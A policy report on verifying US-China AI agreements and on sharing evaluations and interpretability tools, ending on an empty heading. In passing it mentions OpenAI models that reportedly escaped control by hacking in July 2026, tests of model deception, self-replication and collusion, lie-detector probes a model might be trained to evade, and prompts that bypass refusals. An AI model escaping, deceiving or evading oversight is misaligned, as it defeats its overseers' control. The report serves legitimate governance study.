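*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper by Chinese, American and European researchers, divides verification methods for AI into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based ones, and describes the three as complementary and at different stages of maturity. Governments first have to turn their goals into claims that someone can check, such as "we ran these tests on this model before releasing it" rather than "we develop AI responsibly." According to *Mechanisms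 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), in many schemes the monitored party makes such a claim and then gives enough access to confirm it.

An audit is a familiar kind of oversight. Suppose a developer has promised to test every new frontier model for help with biological weapons. It declares in confidence which models it has trained, which tests it ran and the results. Auditors visit with an escort, pick a few models at random from the declaration and read the test records on the company's screens. They watch staff repeat some tests, and they interview engineers separately to see whether their accounts agree. They report whether the declaration was accurate and leave their notes behind. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the European Union, the United States and China already have laws or initiatives that provide for audits, but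 that these include reports written by the developers, which can't replace outside checks.

Human auditors, however, will remember the secrets they see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests limiting how much auditors see, or even physically isolating auditors who volunteer for it. An AI agent could do the work instead, because the parties could wipe its memory afterwards. But they would have to agree on a model that neither suspected of carrying hidden instructions.

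Staff are another source of evidence. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a large secret violation might involve many people who could report it. Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send employees to an office guarded by the verifier, each for the same length of time so the employer cannot tell who reported something. This needs no new technology and could start soon. It would work less well against a government that used a few carefully vetted people, and companies may need fewer people as AI takes over more engineering.

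### Commitments and spot checks

Proof-based methods replace some of the trust in people with mathematics. Many of them start from a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. With the common function SHA-256, the fingerprint is always 256 bits long. Changing one weight out of a trillion gives a completely different fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to recover the file from the fingerprint or to find two files that share one. A developer can therefore commit itself to a set of weights without showing them by handing over

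c = H(w, s)

where w is the file, s is a random number that the developer keeps secret and H is the hash function. The random number stops an outsider from guessing the contents of the file and checking the guess. Nobody could guess a trillion weights, but the protection matters for short records such as a customer's question.

A commitment stops the developer from swapping the file later. To find out how the developer made or used the weights, the verifier needs spot checks. Baker and colleagues describe how these could work for training. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during the run and declares its code and data. The verifier picks a random stretch of training between two saved copies only after the developer has done this. A secured computer repeats that stretch and compares the result with the second copy.

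The secured computer is a small cluster that both sides guard. The verifier supplies the chips and makes sure they run the agreed program, while the developer controls the cables and doors so that only a short answer can leave.

Developers could cheat by writing code that looks like a training program but overwrites the weights with numbers computed elsewhere. They could also join the records of two separate runs, leaving a single false join that a random check would probably miss. Countermeasures include putting the training data in a verifiably random order, running tests that need little computation on every segment of training, and checking that each saved copy of the model shows signs of memorising the data it was just trained on. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. The data also cannot be put in a random order when the model generates it during training,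 as often happens in reinforcement learning.

Honest developers can fail the check too, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. Baker and colleagues think this variation is easy to control when a model is only answering questions. Controlling it across a whole company is much harder, because an update to one mathematics library or compiler can change the results. The developer would have to freeze its software or keep rechecking it. The verifier could allow small differences, but that would give developers some room to cheat.

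Cryptography may eventually remove the need for the guarded cluster. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, explains how one party can run agreed code on its private data and show another that the result is valid without revealing the data. Producing these proofs takes extra computation. In 2024, the zkLLM system needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters, so proving every answer from a frontier model this way would be far too slow. Repeating a random sample of the model's calculations takes less computation.

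### Taps and power meters at a data centre

Some agreements would require checks on everything a data centre does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), for example, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training. Under such a limit, a developer could pass every check on its declared models while secretly training another, so the verifier would also need evidence from the computing infrastructure.

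A network tap copies data passing along a cable. Both sides would inspect the taps and install them between servers. Each tap would record only a random sample, because a full recording at 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. A secured computer would then compare the sample with the declared job, and only the result would leave the building. Nobody has fully solved the comparison step, which has to show that the cluster ran the declared program and nothing else. If the traffic is encrypted, the developer would also have to give the secured computer the keys.

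Power meters are simpler. They show how long the chips were active, and the verifier works out how much of that time the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × share of peak achieved)

Training the hypothetical trillion-parameter model takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. On 50,000 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed, that is about 83 million chip-hours, or ten weeks. If the meters show 14 weeks of activity, the developer has another 34 million chip-hours to explain.

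The weak point is the assumed efficiency of 40 per cent. If the engineers reached 50 per cent, they would finish in eight weeks and could spend the other two on a secret job a quarter as large as the declared one, and the total chip-hours would still add up. The verifier could assume 50 per cent instead, but then an honest developer that reached only 40 could not account for 17 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such a developer technical help to become more efficient. They acknowledge that this would be technology transfer, though they expect the gains to be limited. In this case, that help would spread part of a training recipe. A better option may be to combine power readings with other physical measurements, which might reveal that the developer had changed its methods.

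Taps and meters only work in data centres that the verifier knows about, so inspectors would have to track samples of chips from the factory until their destruction. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of such methods, covers specialised AI chips and leaves open whether someone could use consumer chips to break an agreement.

### Proving that the deployed model is the tested one

Suppose an American developer wants to show a Chinese institute that the model it sells is the one that passed an agreed safety test. It could do so in five steps:

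1. Before the test, the developer gives the institute a fingerprint of the weights and of the safeguards around them.
2. The secured computer loads the model, confirms the fingerprint and runs the test. The institute receives the result.
3. After release, the developer records each question, the answer and the settings that produced it. At the end of each day it sends the institute one fingerprint covering all the records.
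4. The institute picks 300 records at random. The secured computer checks that they belong to the day's fingerprint, then runs the questions again on the tested model.
5. The institute receives a pass or fail for each record.

The developer has to commit to the day's records before it knows which ones the institute will pick. The institute also needs some assurance that the records are complete, so it could buy answers through ordinary customer accounts and ask for proof that those answers appear in them.

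| What the institute learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|
| Whether the model passed the test | The weights |
| Whether the sampled answers came from that model | Customers' questions and the model's answers |
| How often the developer changes the model | The training data and recipe |
| Possibly the type of chip and how many answers the model gives | Other work in the data centre |

The institute can also keep its test questions secret, provided the developer can confirm that the test releases only the result. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published in the newsletter amodo, recommends a similar division, in which a narrow set of claims can be checked without access to weights, customer data or evaluation sets. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published on the website of Tsinghua University's security centre, also calls for tamper-evident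 records of which model ran and what it did. The idea therefore has some support among Chinese experts, although that does not commit their government.

Pass-or-fail answers reveal very little information. At 300 bits a day, smuggling out two terabytes of weights through them would take about 150 million years. But even a single bit can reveal something valuable, such as whether the model uses a certain design, so the developer should read the checking program before it runs.

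If the developer secretly used another model for 1 per cent of its answers, the 300 checks would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it used the other model for only one answer in 100,000, perhaps for a single military customer, the chance would fall to 0.3 per cent. The method therefore suits products with millions of users better than small, secret uses. It is also inconvenient for developers that change their models often, because even a compressed version of the same weights has a new fingerprint, and someone has to decide whether it needs a new test. Even a perfect match does not show that the test itself was adequate.

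### How ready the methods are

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for example that developers could spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. One of its schemes needs special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

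Baker and colleagues reached a similar view the same month. They think interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation, but expect states to be able to evade the technical methods until much more research is done. The most ambitious version of network monitoring might need a tap for every AI chip, or millions of taps. Features built into the chips would be more precise, but if the present chips turned out to be insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By comparison, the research grants they list for 2024 and 2025 total at most $14.1 million.

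At least one pilot has tested a related technology. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran confidential safety evaluations using confidential computing, in which hardware protects data during a calculation and signs a record of which program ran. The pilot involved a friendly government and a willing company, which made it much easier than one between rivals.

Later work shows that much remains to be done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found confidential computing better suited to checks on a single chip than to a whole frontier training run. Even answering a question with the hypothetical trillion-parameter model takes sixteen chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checks, but the design is only schematic. Cankaya's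 *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system that states could add to existing data centres. Cankaya calls it a working draft and asks engineers to point out its mistakes.

### Spying, sabotage and chip designs

Inspectors who visit a data centre might map it for a later attack, noting where the power enters, how the cooling works and which doors the guards watch. Escorts and an agreed route limit what they can learn, as managed access does at nuclear sites. Inspectors can also read the monitoring devices on site, so the devices don't have to send data abroad. Revealing the location is probably a smaller concern, because satellites can often find large data centres. Baker and colleagues also note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

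Monitoring devices could also contain the backdoors that Bucknall and colleagues warn about in shared software, and a network tap would be an especially good place for one. The main defence is to keep the device simple, use the same published design in both countries and let each side watch the manufacturing. The host can then take apart a random sample, much as inspectors could with information barriers. Devices that only observe are easier to accept than chips that stop working without the verifier's permission. A rival that controlled such permission could shut down a country's AI industry, and Pakistani officials had a similar fear about American nuclear locks. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

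Chip designs are the hardest secret to protect. Before a Chinese verifier could trust a security feature inside an American chip, it might want to see the design and compare it with real chips by removing their layers one by one and examining them under an electron microscope. American export controls exist partly to keep such knowledge from China. Baker and colleagues reply that thieves have reportedly taken much of the leading chip technology already. That is less reassuring for the newest chips, whose designs may still be secret. They also propose putting the security functions in a small, separate part of the chip with an open design, though the verifier would still have to confirm that the rest of the chip used it.

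Separate monitoring devices avoid much of the risk of exposing chip design secrets. Taps between servers require little knowledge of the chips, but they miss what passes between chips inside a server. Tapping those internal links would mean modifying Nvidia's proprietary connections, which could expose design secrets. For a first agreement between the United States and China, taps between servers are probably the better choice, even though they are less precise.

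Developing verification tools in the open partly addresses the concern about sabotage. Anyone can look for hidden functions in a published design, and American export controls do not cover published technology. One expert told Baker and colleagues that one hardware security laboratory does about 90 per cent of its break-in tests on open-source systems, which are easier to study and whose makers are more willing to fix them. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, would attract more of this work. But companies rarely offer more than $100,000 even for the most serious hardware flaws, and a government that wanted to cheat could easily pay more for a flaw and keep it secret.

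*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that openness could also help cheats in another way, because people trying to evade verification could use research on it as a guide. Harack and colleagues recommend making the infrastructure transparent while keeping the content of tests secret. For a network tap, the two countries could publish the circuit design and software but keep secret which traffic the tap will sample. Both would still have a reason to report flaws in the published part, since a country that hides a flaw has to assume its rival may have found it too.

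## Evaluations of dangerous capabilities

A government can share some parts of an evaluation and keep others secret, just as it can publish the design of a network tap without revealing which traffic the tap will sample. A test of whether a model can break into a company's network has at least five parts: the software that runs the test, a written protocol, the questions or tasks, the elicitation methods, and the results. Bucknall and colleagues graded evaluations as a whole, but what a government reveals depends heavily on which parts it shares.

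| Layer | Example in a hacking test | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Test software | A program that hands tasks to the model and records its actions | Almost nothing |
| Written protocol | Ten attempts per task, with a fixed limit on computation | Little, apart from hints about what worries the testers |
| Test questions | A simulated company network with hidden flaws | A target for builders, and sometimes secret knowledge |
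| Elicitation methods | Prompts, tools and extra training | Ways to make similar models perform better |
| Results | "The model took over the network in one of ten attempts" | How capable the model is |

### Software and protocols

Test software is the easiest part of an evaluation to share, because governments and their partners have already published it. Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, both connect a model to a set of tasks and score what it does. Bucknall and colleagues think such software probably exposes no sensitive national information. A rival could use it to test a model built for attacks, but could also write similar software fairly easily.

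A protocol sets out what the test is meant to measure, how many attempts the model gets and who marks the answers. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) recommends that the British and American institutes share testing standards and software by default with the international network of institutes. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed methods or the results for models already on the market. Thurnherr would normally withhold results for unreleased models, partly because companies might stop giving the institutes early access if such results leaked to competitors.

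The network finished its first guide to best practice in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers the choice of benchmarks, ways to make results comparable, elicitation and record-keeping. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the American and Chinese governments to exchange testing protocols too, but not to discuss Chinese access to American models. This is feasible because each country can apply the same protocol to its own models. Using one method everywhere carries some risk, though. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture", in which institutes that have copied the same flawed test would all miss the same problem.

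### Questions that builders can aim at

Engineers improve a model faster when they can measure their progress. If they have a good test of whether a model can write working attack code, they can try fifty versions of a training method and keep the one that scores best. A set of hard test questions can therefore help a rival even if it contains no secrets. Guest and Williams add that a country may not want its rivals to measure their own models' offensive abilities, because a rival that does not know what its models can do will find it harder to plan attacks with them.

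Publishing test questions can also make the test unreliable, because the questions are likely to end up in the training data of later models, which may memorize the answers. Even countries with nothing to hide from their partners therefore have a reason to keep some questions private. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI Safety Institute proposes withholding part of each question set as a control. If a model scores 90 per cent on the public questions and 70 per cent on equally hard private ones, it was probably trained on the public ones. Developers can also use published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training, so the institute thinks withholding questions makes much difference only if the proportion withheld is large.

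When testing whether a model can help someone make weapons, the answer key can be more sensitive than the questions. For example, testers need the correct procedure for making a nerve agent to grade a model's advice on it.

### Elicitation can make a model more capable

A tester who discovers a better prompt for a task has, in effect, improved the model at that task, and developers can build the technique into their products. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling models to "think step by step". Testers found that this made models do much better on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their reasoning models.

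Extra attempts can make a large difference too. If a model succeeds with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 10 per cent chance of completing a task on each attempt has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An attacker needs no secret technique to repeat attempts, but does need to recognise a successful one, and a tester's automatic marking program would do that. Testers may also train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and their method could help anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model do the same.

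Guest and Williams would rather share tests for evasive abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself to a server outside its developer's control, than tests for offensive ones. A rival could hardly use a model as a weapon if the model escaped the rival's control. The distinction is useful but looks weaker than it did in 2024, because the OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 did so partly by hacking. A good test of escape may therefore also test hacking. Guest and Williams also accept that methods for testing whether a model can act on its own might help people build better agents of any kind.

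### A biology test in three parts

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) was an early attempt at a test that everyone could use. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and academic partners released it in March 2024 with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions covered knowledge close to what a weapon maker would need without giving the most dangerous steps, and the researchers removed especially hazardous questions before release. When they trained a model to forget the kind of material in the public set, its score on the removed questions also fell, which is some evidence that the public questions were a fair proxy.

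WMDP was nearly too easy from the start, since GPT-4 answered about 82 per cent of the biology questions correctly. A model can also know the facts without being able to help a beginner in a laboratory. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio and its partners introduced in 2025, is closer to practical work, with 322 questions about what had gone wrong in virus experiments. Expert virologists scored 22 per cent on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent on the test. This test is more informative than WMDP but less public, because its makers gave the questions only to selected organisations.

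Canada's institute distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, what they should tell trusted bodies such as governments, and what they should tell the model's developer. A country could divide the information from a test in a similar way. Suppose Britain wants to know whether models can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. It could publish the software, the protocol and 200 questions about ordinary laboratory biology, along with each model's score and margin of error. The margin matters because a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right might score anywhere from 74 to 89 on similar questions, so one that gets 87 may be no better.

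Britain also shows its allies 200 questions on troubleshooting work with viruses, along with the prompts that got round the models' refusals. Allied testers use this material on a British computer and take home only the scores. A final set of questions draws on classified knowledge of past weapons programmes and stays in Britain, where cleared staff run it. Allies learn only whether a model crossed a threshold that Britain announced in advance. The developer gets enough detail about any failed safeguard to repair it.

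The public questions are useful abroad only if models' scores on them predict their scores on the secret ones. Britain could test 20 models on both sets and publish the correlation between the two rankings. If the correlation were 0.9, a country with no weapons experts could use the public test as an early warning. But the correlation would probably fall once developers trained their models on the public questions, or trained them to fail those questions, so Britain would have to keep measuring it.

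Deciding who counts as an ally is harder. Canada's institute lists the members of the international network among those that could receive methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. Thurnherr is more cautious and would share the most sensitive information only in bilateral exchanges with particular countries. For biology, where a single leaked prompt could do great harm, Thurnherr's approach seems safer.

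### What the national institutes have tested together

The network's joint tests have mostly avoided these problems by using public or fairly harmless material. In a pilot in November 2024, the institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, mistakes in summaries and performance in several languages. They ran the tests on both Moonshot and Inspect to learn how to make the two work together. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), described mainly the method and reported little about how the model performed. Singapore, Japan and Britain then led an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry.

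*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a third, more ambitious exercise, which tested AI agents. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part. The United States did not, although the testers used American code for some of the hacking tasks.

Half of the exercise dealt with fraud and leaks of private information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that no real money or data could move. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, and Kenya contributed ten. The larger agent, a closed model, passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and the smaller open-weight agent passed about 23 per cent. Some failures were technical and had little to do with safety, for example when a translator had changed a name in the task but not in the tool. Two AI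 models also marked the agents' behaviour. They disagreed with human markers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the model and language, and were usually too lenient. A government that receives a foreign safety score therefore needs to know who or what marked the tests.

For the other half, testers gave two open-weight models 119 public hacking exercises and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text the models could process hardly helped. This suggests that simple elicitation tricks sometimes help little and so would be safe to share. But both models solved few of the harder exercises under any settings, and a stronger model might respond differently. Seah and colleagues identify the models only by letter but publish most other details, which they could do because the tasks were already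 public or not very dangerous.

UK AISI and CAISI tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026, a week after its release and shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish its weights. They used ExploitBench, a public test with 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, whereas the best American models did in about half of the tasks.

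UK AISI and CAISI also tested the models in a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The assessment reports the size of the network and the scores, but not the route through it. The simulation had no defenders, so a real company with a competent security team would be harder to attack.

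For these tests, the institutes ran the closed American models with some safeguards switched off, presumably with the companies' help. A Chinese institute could not do this. If it tested the public versions, it would probably underestimate the models' capabilities, and the two governments could then disagree about the danger despite using identical questions.

Some evaluation results help other governments without teaching anyone to hack. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes UK AISI's finding that recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Other countries can use this finding to estimate how soon a new hacking ability will become publicly available, although UK AISI cautions that it does not show whether open-weight models will match the latest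 jumps in frontier models' abilities.

Those jumps have continued. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned organisations to reassess their risks after two models solved UK AISI's hardest simulated network, which contained no planted flaw. The NCSC advised companies to expose fewer systems to the internet, which they could do without knowing how the models had got in.

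### Shanghai AI Lab's tests

Chinese researchers have been testing for many of the same dangers. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab published an assessment of Chinese and American models in seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. For each area, the lab set a yellow line, beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards, and a red line, beyond which development and deployment should stop until the danger has been dealt with.

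No model crossed any red line, or the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and a few reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. For biological and chemical weapons, the lab said it could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line. Anthropic had reached a similar position two months earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This overlap makes plausible Singer's account that Anthropic's Jack Clark found the Chinese and American results similar.

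The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Chinese lab took some of its tests from public Western benchmarks. If those benchmarks overstate a danger, both sides will overstate it. The two sides also chose their own thresholds, so the Chinese lab's yellow line may not match an American lab's safeguard level. The 2025 results are also too old to describe current models, which are far better at hacking. Still, if the American government refused to discuss the general design of these tests, it would withhold little that Shanghai AI Lab does not already have. The same is not true of secret questions and newer elicitation methods.

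### Testing without handing over questions or weights

Companies can test one another's models through the same connection that customers use. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. According to SQ Magazine, they found worrying behaviour in some of the models, particularly flattery of users and willingness to help with misuse. Neither company handed over weights, and both published their findings. But sending questions to a competitor's servers reveals them to the competitor, which could use them to train its next model. This is a much more serious problem for questions about nerve agents than for questions that test for flattery.

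Confidential computing, which UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined tried in a pilot, can protect both the developer's model and the tester's questions. Both are encrypted and sent to a sealed computer, which releases only the score.

The drawback of a sealed test is that testers see only a score, which makes it hard to draw out everything a model can do. Good testers read a model's failed attempts, guess what went wrong and try a different prompt. From a score alone, they can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused to answer or misunderstood the format. They could practise on an open-weight model first, but what works on that model may not work on another. They could also put an AI agent that both sides trust inside the sealed computer to improve the prompts. Until someone shows that this works well, a low score from a sealed test is weak evidence that a model is safe, though a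 high score is quite good evidence that it is dangerous.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

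The finding had already reached an ally through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC learned of it from its American partner. On 3 December, the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but he would not name the algorithms either. The American partner had therefore shared at least enough for the British government to call the finding valid, while the public received only a warning.

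Sharing a result without the method worked here because people can act on the warning alone. The remedy is to move to the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. A bank can do this without knowing how the attack works. A warning alone would not be enough for a flaw in a model's safeguards, because the developer needs to see the prompt that got through to fix the flaw.

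Outsiders have much less evidence to work with. Anthropic's earlier attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, was easier to check because the company published it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the attack affected no system in everyday use, so publishing it did little harm. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, points out that anyone can run such an attack on a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. A method that only speeds up an attack is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

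The December announcement included no code or proof. The evidence for it is indirect. Two competing companies reported similar findings, the British government called the discovery valid, and both companies moved up their own switch to the new standards to the first half of 2027. The earlier switch is persuasive because it is expensive. But these sources are not fully independent, because the companies coordinated their statement with the US government and Britain heard about the discovery from it.

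The companies could have allowed a stronger check, in which an outside cryptographer creates a new key and asks them to break it. A correct answer would prove that they have a working attack without revealing how it works, though it would reveal which algorithm is weak. This test is possible only if someone has enough computing power to carry out the attack. A more modest option is to commit to the full paper now by publishing its digital fingerprint, and to release the paper after most systems have switched.

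Secrecy also caused confusion. A separate NSA notice called the discoveries a "significant threat", while the three agencies' announcement said there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets. Even a result published without its method gives away information, because any laboratory with a strong enough model now knows that today's cryptography has weaknesses to find and that two other laboratories found them with AI.

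## Interpretability, alignment methods and safeguards

An AI developer usually needs more than a warning to make a model safer, whereas a bank can act on a bare warning about weak cryptography. Suppose an American company has built a detector that flags its model's lies. It could share with a Chinese partner a finding (such detectors work on large models), a tool (the code for building one) or a result (the detector caught 90 per cent of the lies in a test). The tool would help the partner most, but whether it is safe to share depends on what it contains.

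### What interpretability researchers need

Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. They record them, change some to see how the answer changes, and calculate how much each one contributed to the answer. To do this, they need either the model's weights or a service that exposes the activations.

A lie detector of this kind can be very simple. Researchers collect activations while the model handles true and false statements, then fit a formula that separates the two:

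score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where the a's are the activations at one layer and the w's are the fitted numbers. A high score suggests a lie. The fitted numbers work only for the model they came from, because other models arrange their activations differently. A partner therefore needs only the procedure, which the company can publish.

Interpretability tools have already spread between countries. In 2023 Anthropic helped popularise sparse autoencoders, extra networks that separate a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. The next year Google DeepMind published a large set of them for its Gemma models, and researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built another set for one of Meta's Llama models. American and Chinese researchers also work together directly. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors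 on American AI safety papers, though most of those papers have no foreign co-authors.

Most published interpretability research provides little information about frontier models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers. About 61 per cent of those released since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Papers on weak models are safer to share but less useful, since a method that works on those models may fail on stronger ones.

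### Studying a model on someone else's computers

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is an American service that lets researchers examine large open-weight models without running them on their own computers. Northeastern University developed it with public money, and the models run on a supercomputer in Illinois. A researcher writes a few lines of code specifying which prompt to run, which activations to change and which numbers to send back. NDIF's software inserts these instructions into the model's calculation and returns only the requested numbers. In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues raised three numbers inside a small Llama model, and it produced "lie" instead of "truth".

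NDIF offers the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, and versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, according to NDIF's *Get Started*. American researchers can therefore study a Chinese model closely without an agreement between the governments. The software is free worldwide, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, only people with an American affiliation or collaborator can use the publicly funded computing. This rule rations computing time and does not protect secrets, because anyone with enough chips can download and run the same models.

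A closed model would need protection against theft. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes hosting closed models in a facility that caps how fast data can leave. If the cap is low enough, stealing the weights would take all the users' combined bandwidth for months or years, and an alert host would notice.

The cap also restricts legitimate research, because activations take up a lot of space. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers and passes 16,384 numbers per token from each layer to the next. At two bytes per number, a full record of these activations for a 1,000-token prompt takes up about four gigabytes. Two hundred such records would be as large as the model's weights, so a host that let researchers download them freely would struggle to distinguish research from theft of the weights. Researchers would have to analyse the activations on the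 host's computers and download only summaries. The host would also have to stop users from reading the weights directly or calculating them from each layer's inputs and outputs.

Bau wants models to be held by neutral hosts that don't compete with the companies that made them, and suggests America's National Science Foundation as the first. China would not see the foundation as neutral between itself and America, even though it may be neutral between American companies. A host in a third country might be more acceptable to both countries, but it would add another place where the weights could be stolen. NDIF's experience doesn't show that these protections work, because it hosts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can already download.

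### Does understanding a model help to build a stronger one?

Engineers who know how a model does something can try to make it do the same thing better or with less computation. The best-documented case began in 2022, when Anthropic researchers described induction heads. These are parts of a model that find an earlier appearance of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next again. They rely on attention, the mechanism by which a model compares each token with the others. The computation attention requires grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples it.

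Several groups were trying to replace attention with methods whose computation grows with n log n, where n is the number of tokens, rather than with n squared. At 100,000 tokens, that is about 6,000 times fewer steps, though each step may take longer. Their models were bad at recalling earlier words. The Stanford-led team behind a design called H3 drew on the work on induction heads to create small recall puzzles, used them to find out what its model lacked, and added it. According to Hazy Research's *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), models with only a few layers of attention could then match ordinary ones at up to 2.7 billion parameters. The next design, Hyena, was meant to remove attention entirely. The Ermon Group, a Stanford laboratory that worked on it, credits "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers", the family of models that includes most chatbots.

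Potts (2025) gives more examples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Researchers found that image models were using unimportant patches of a picture as scratch space, and that adding blank "register" tokens for this purpose improved the models. Others noticed that language models direct much of their attention to the first token even when it means nothing, a pattern known as an attention sink. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, have a built-in outlet for this surplus attention. Alibaba's Qwen team published a different remedy the same year and used it in its own models. Potts also credits close study of how models track word order with helping them handle very long texts.

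There are good reasons to think the effect is small. Potts wrote to defend interpretability against the charge that it is useless, and he counts almost any careful analysis of a model as interpretability, including work that product engineers would have done anyway. Nvidia and Alibaba released models in 2025 that use attention in only some of their layers, but these models do not use H3 or Hyena. Engineers were also testing designs on recall puzzles before anyone had described induction heads. Nobody has shown that a frontier model owes a large part of its ability to interpretability research done for safety, though a company would have strong reasons to keep such a case secret.

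The benefits for safety are also uncertain. Potts concedes that interpretability had produced no clear safety success by August 2025. When an update that year made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively, people noticed from its answers, and as far as the public knows, the company fixed the problem without examining the model's internals.

For a government, what a project studies probably matters more than whether it counts as interpretability. Research into how models recall long texts is likely to help anyone designing a new model. A tool that detects when a model is lying has fewer uses, although a developer might train a model to evade it. Basic work on both subjects is already public in both countries, so withholding it would achieve little. An unpublished finding about a frontier model's design is a harder case, but a company would probably keep it secret for commercial reasons anyway.

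### A training mistake at Google

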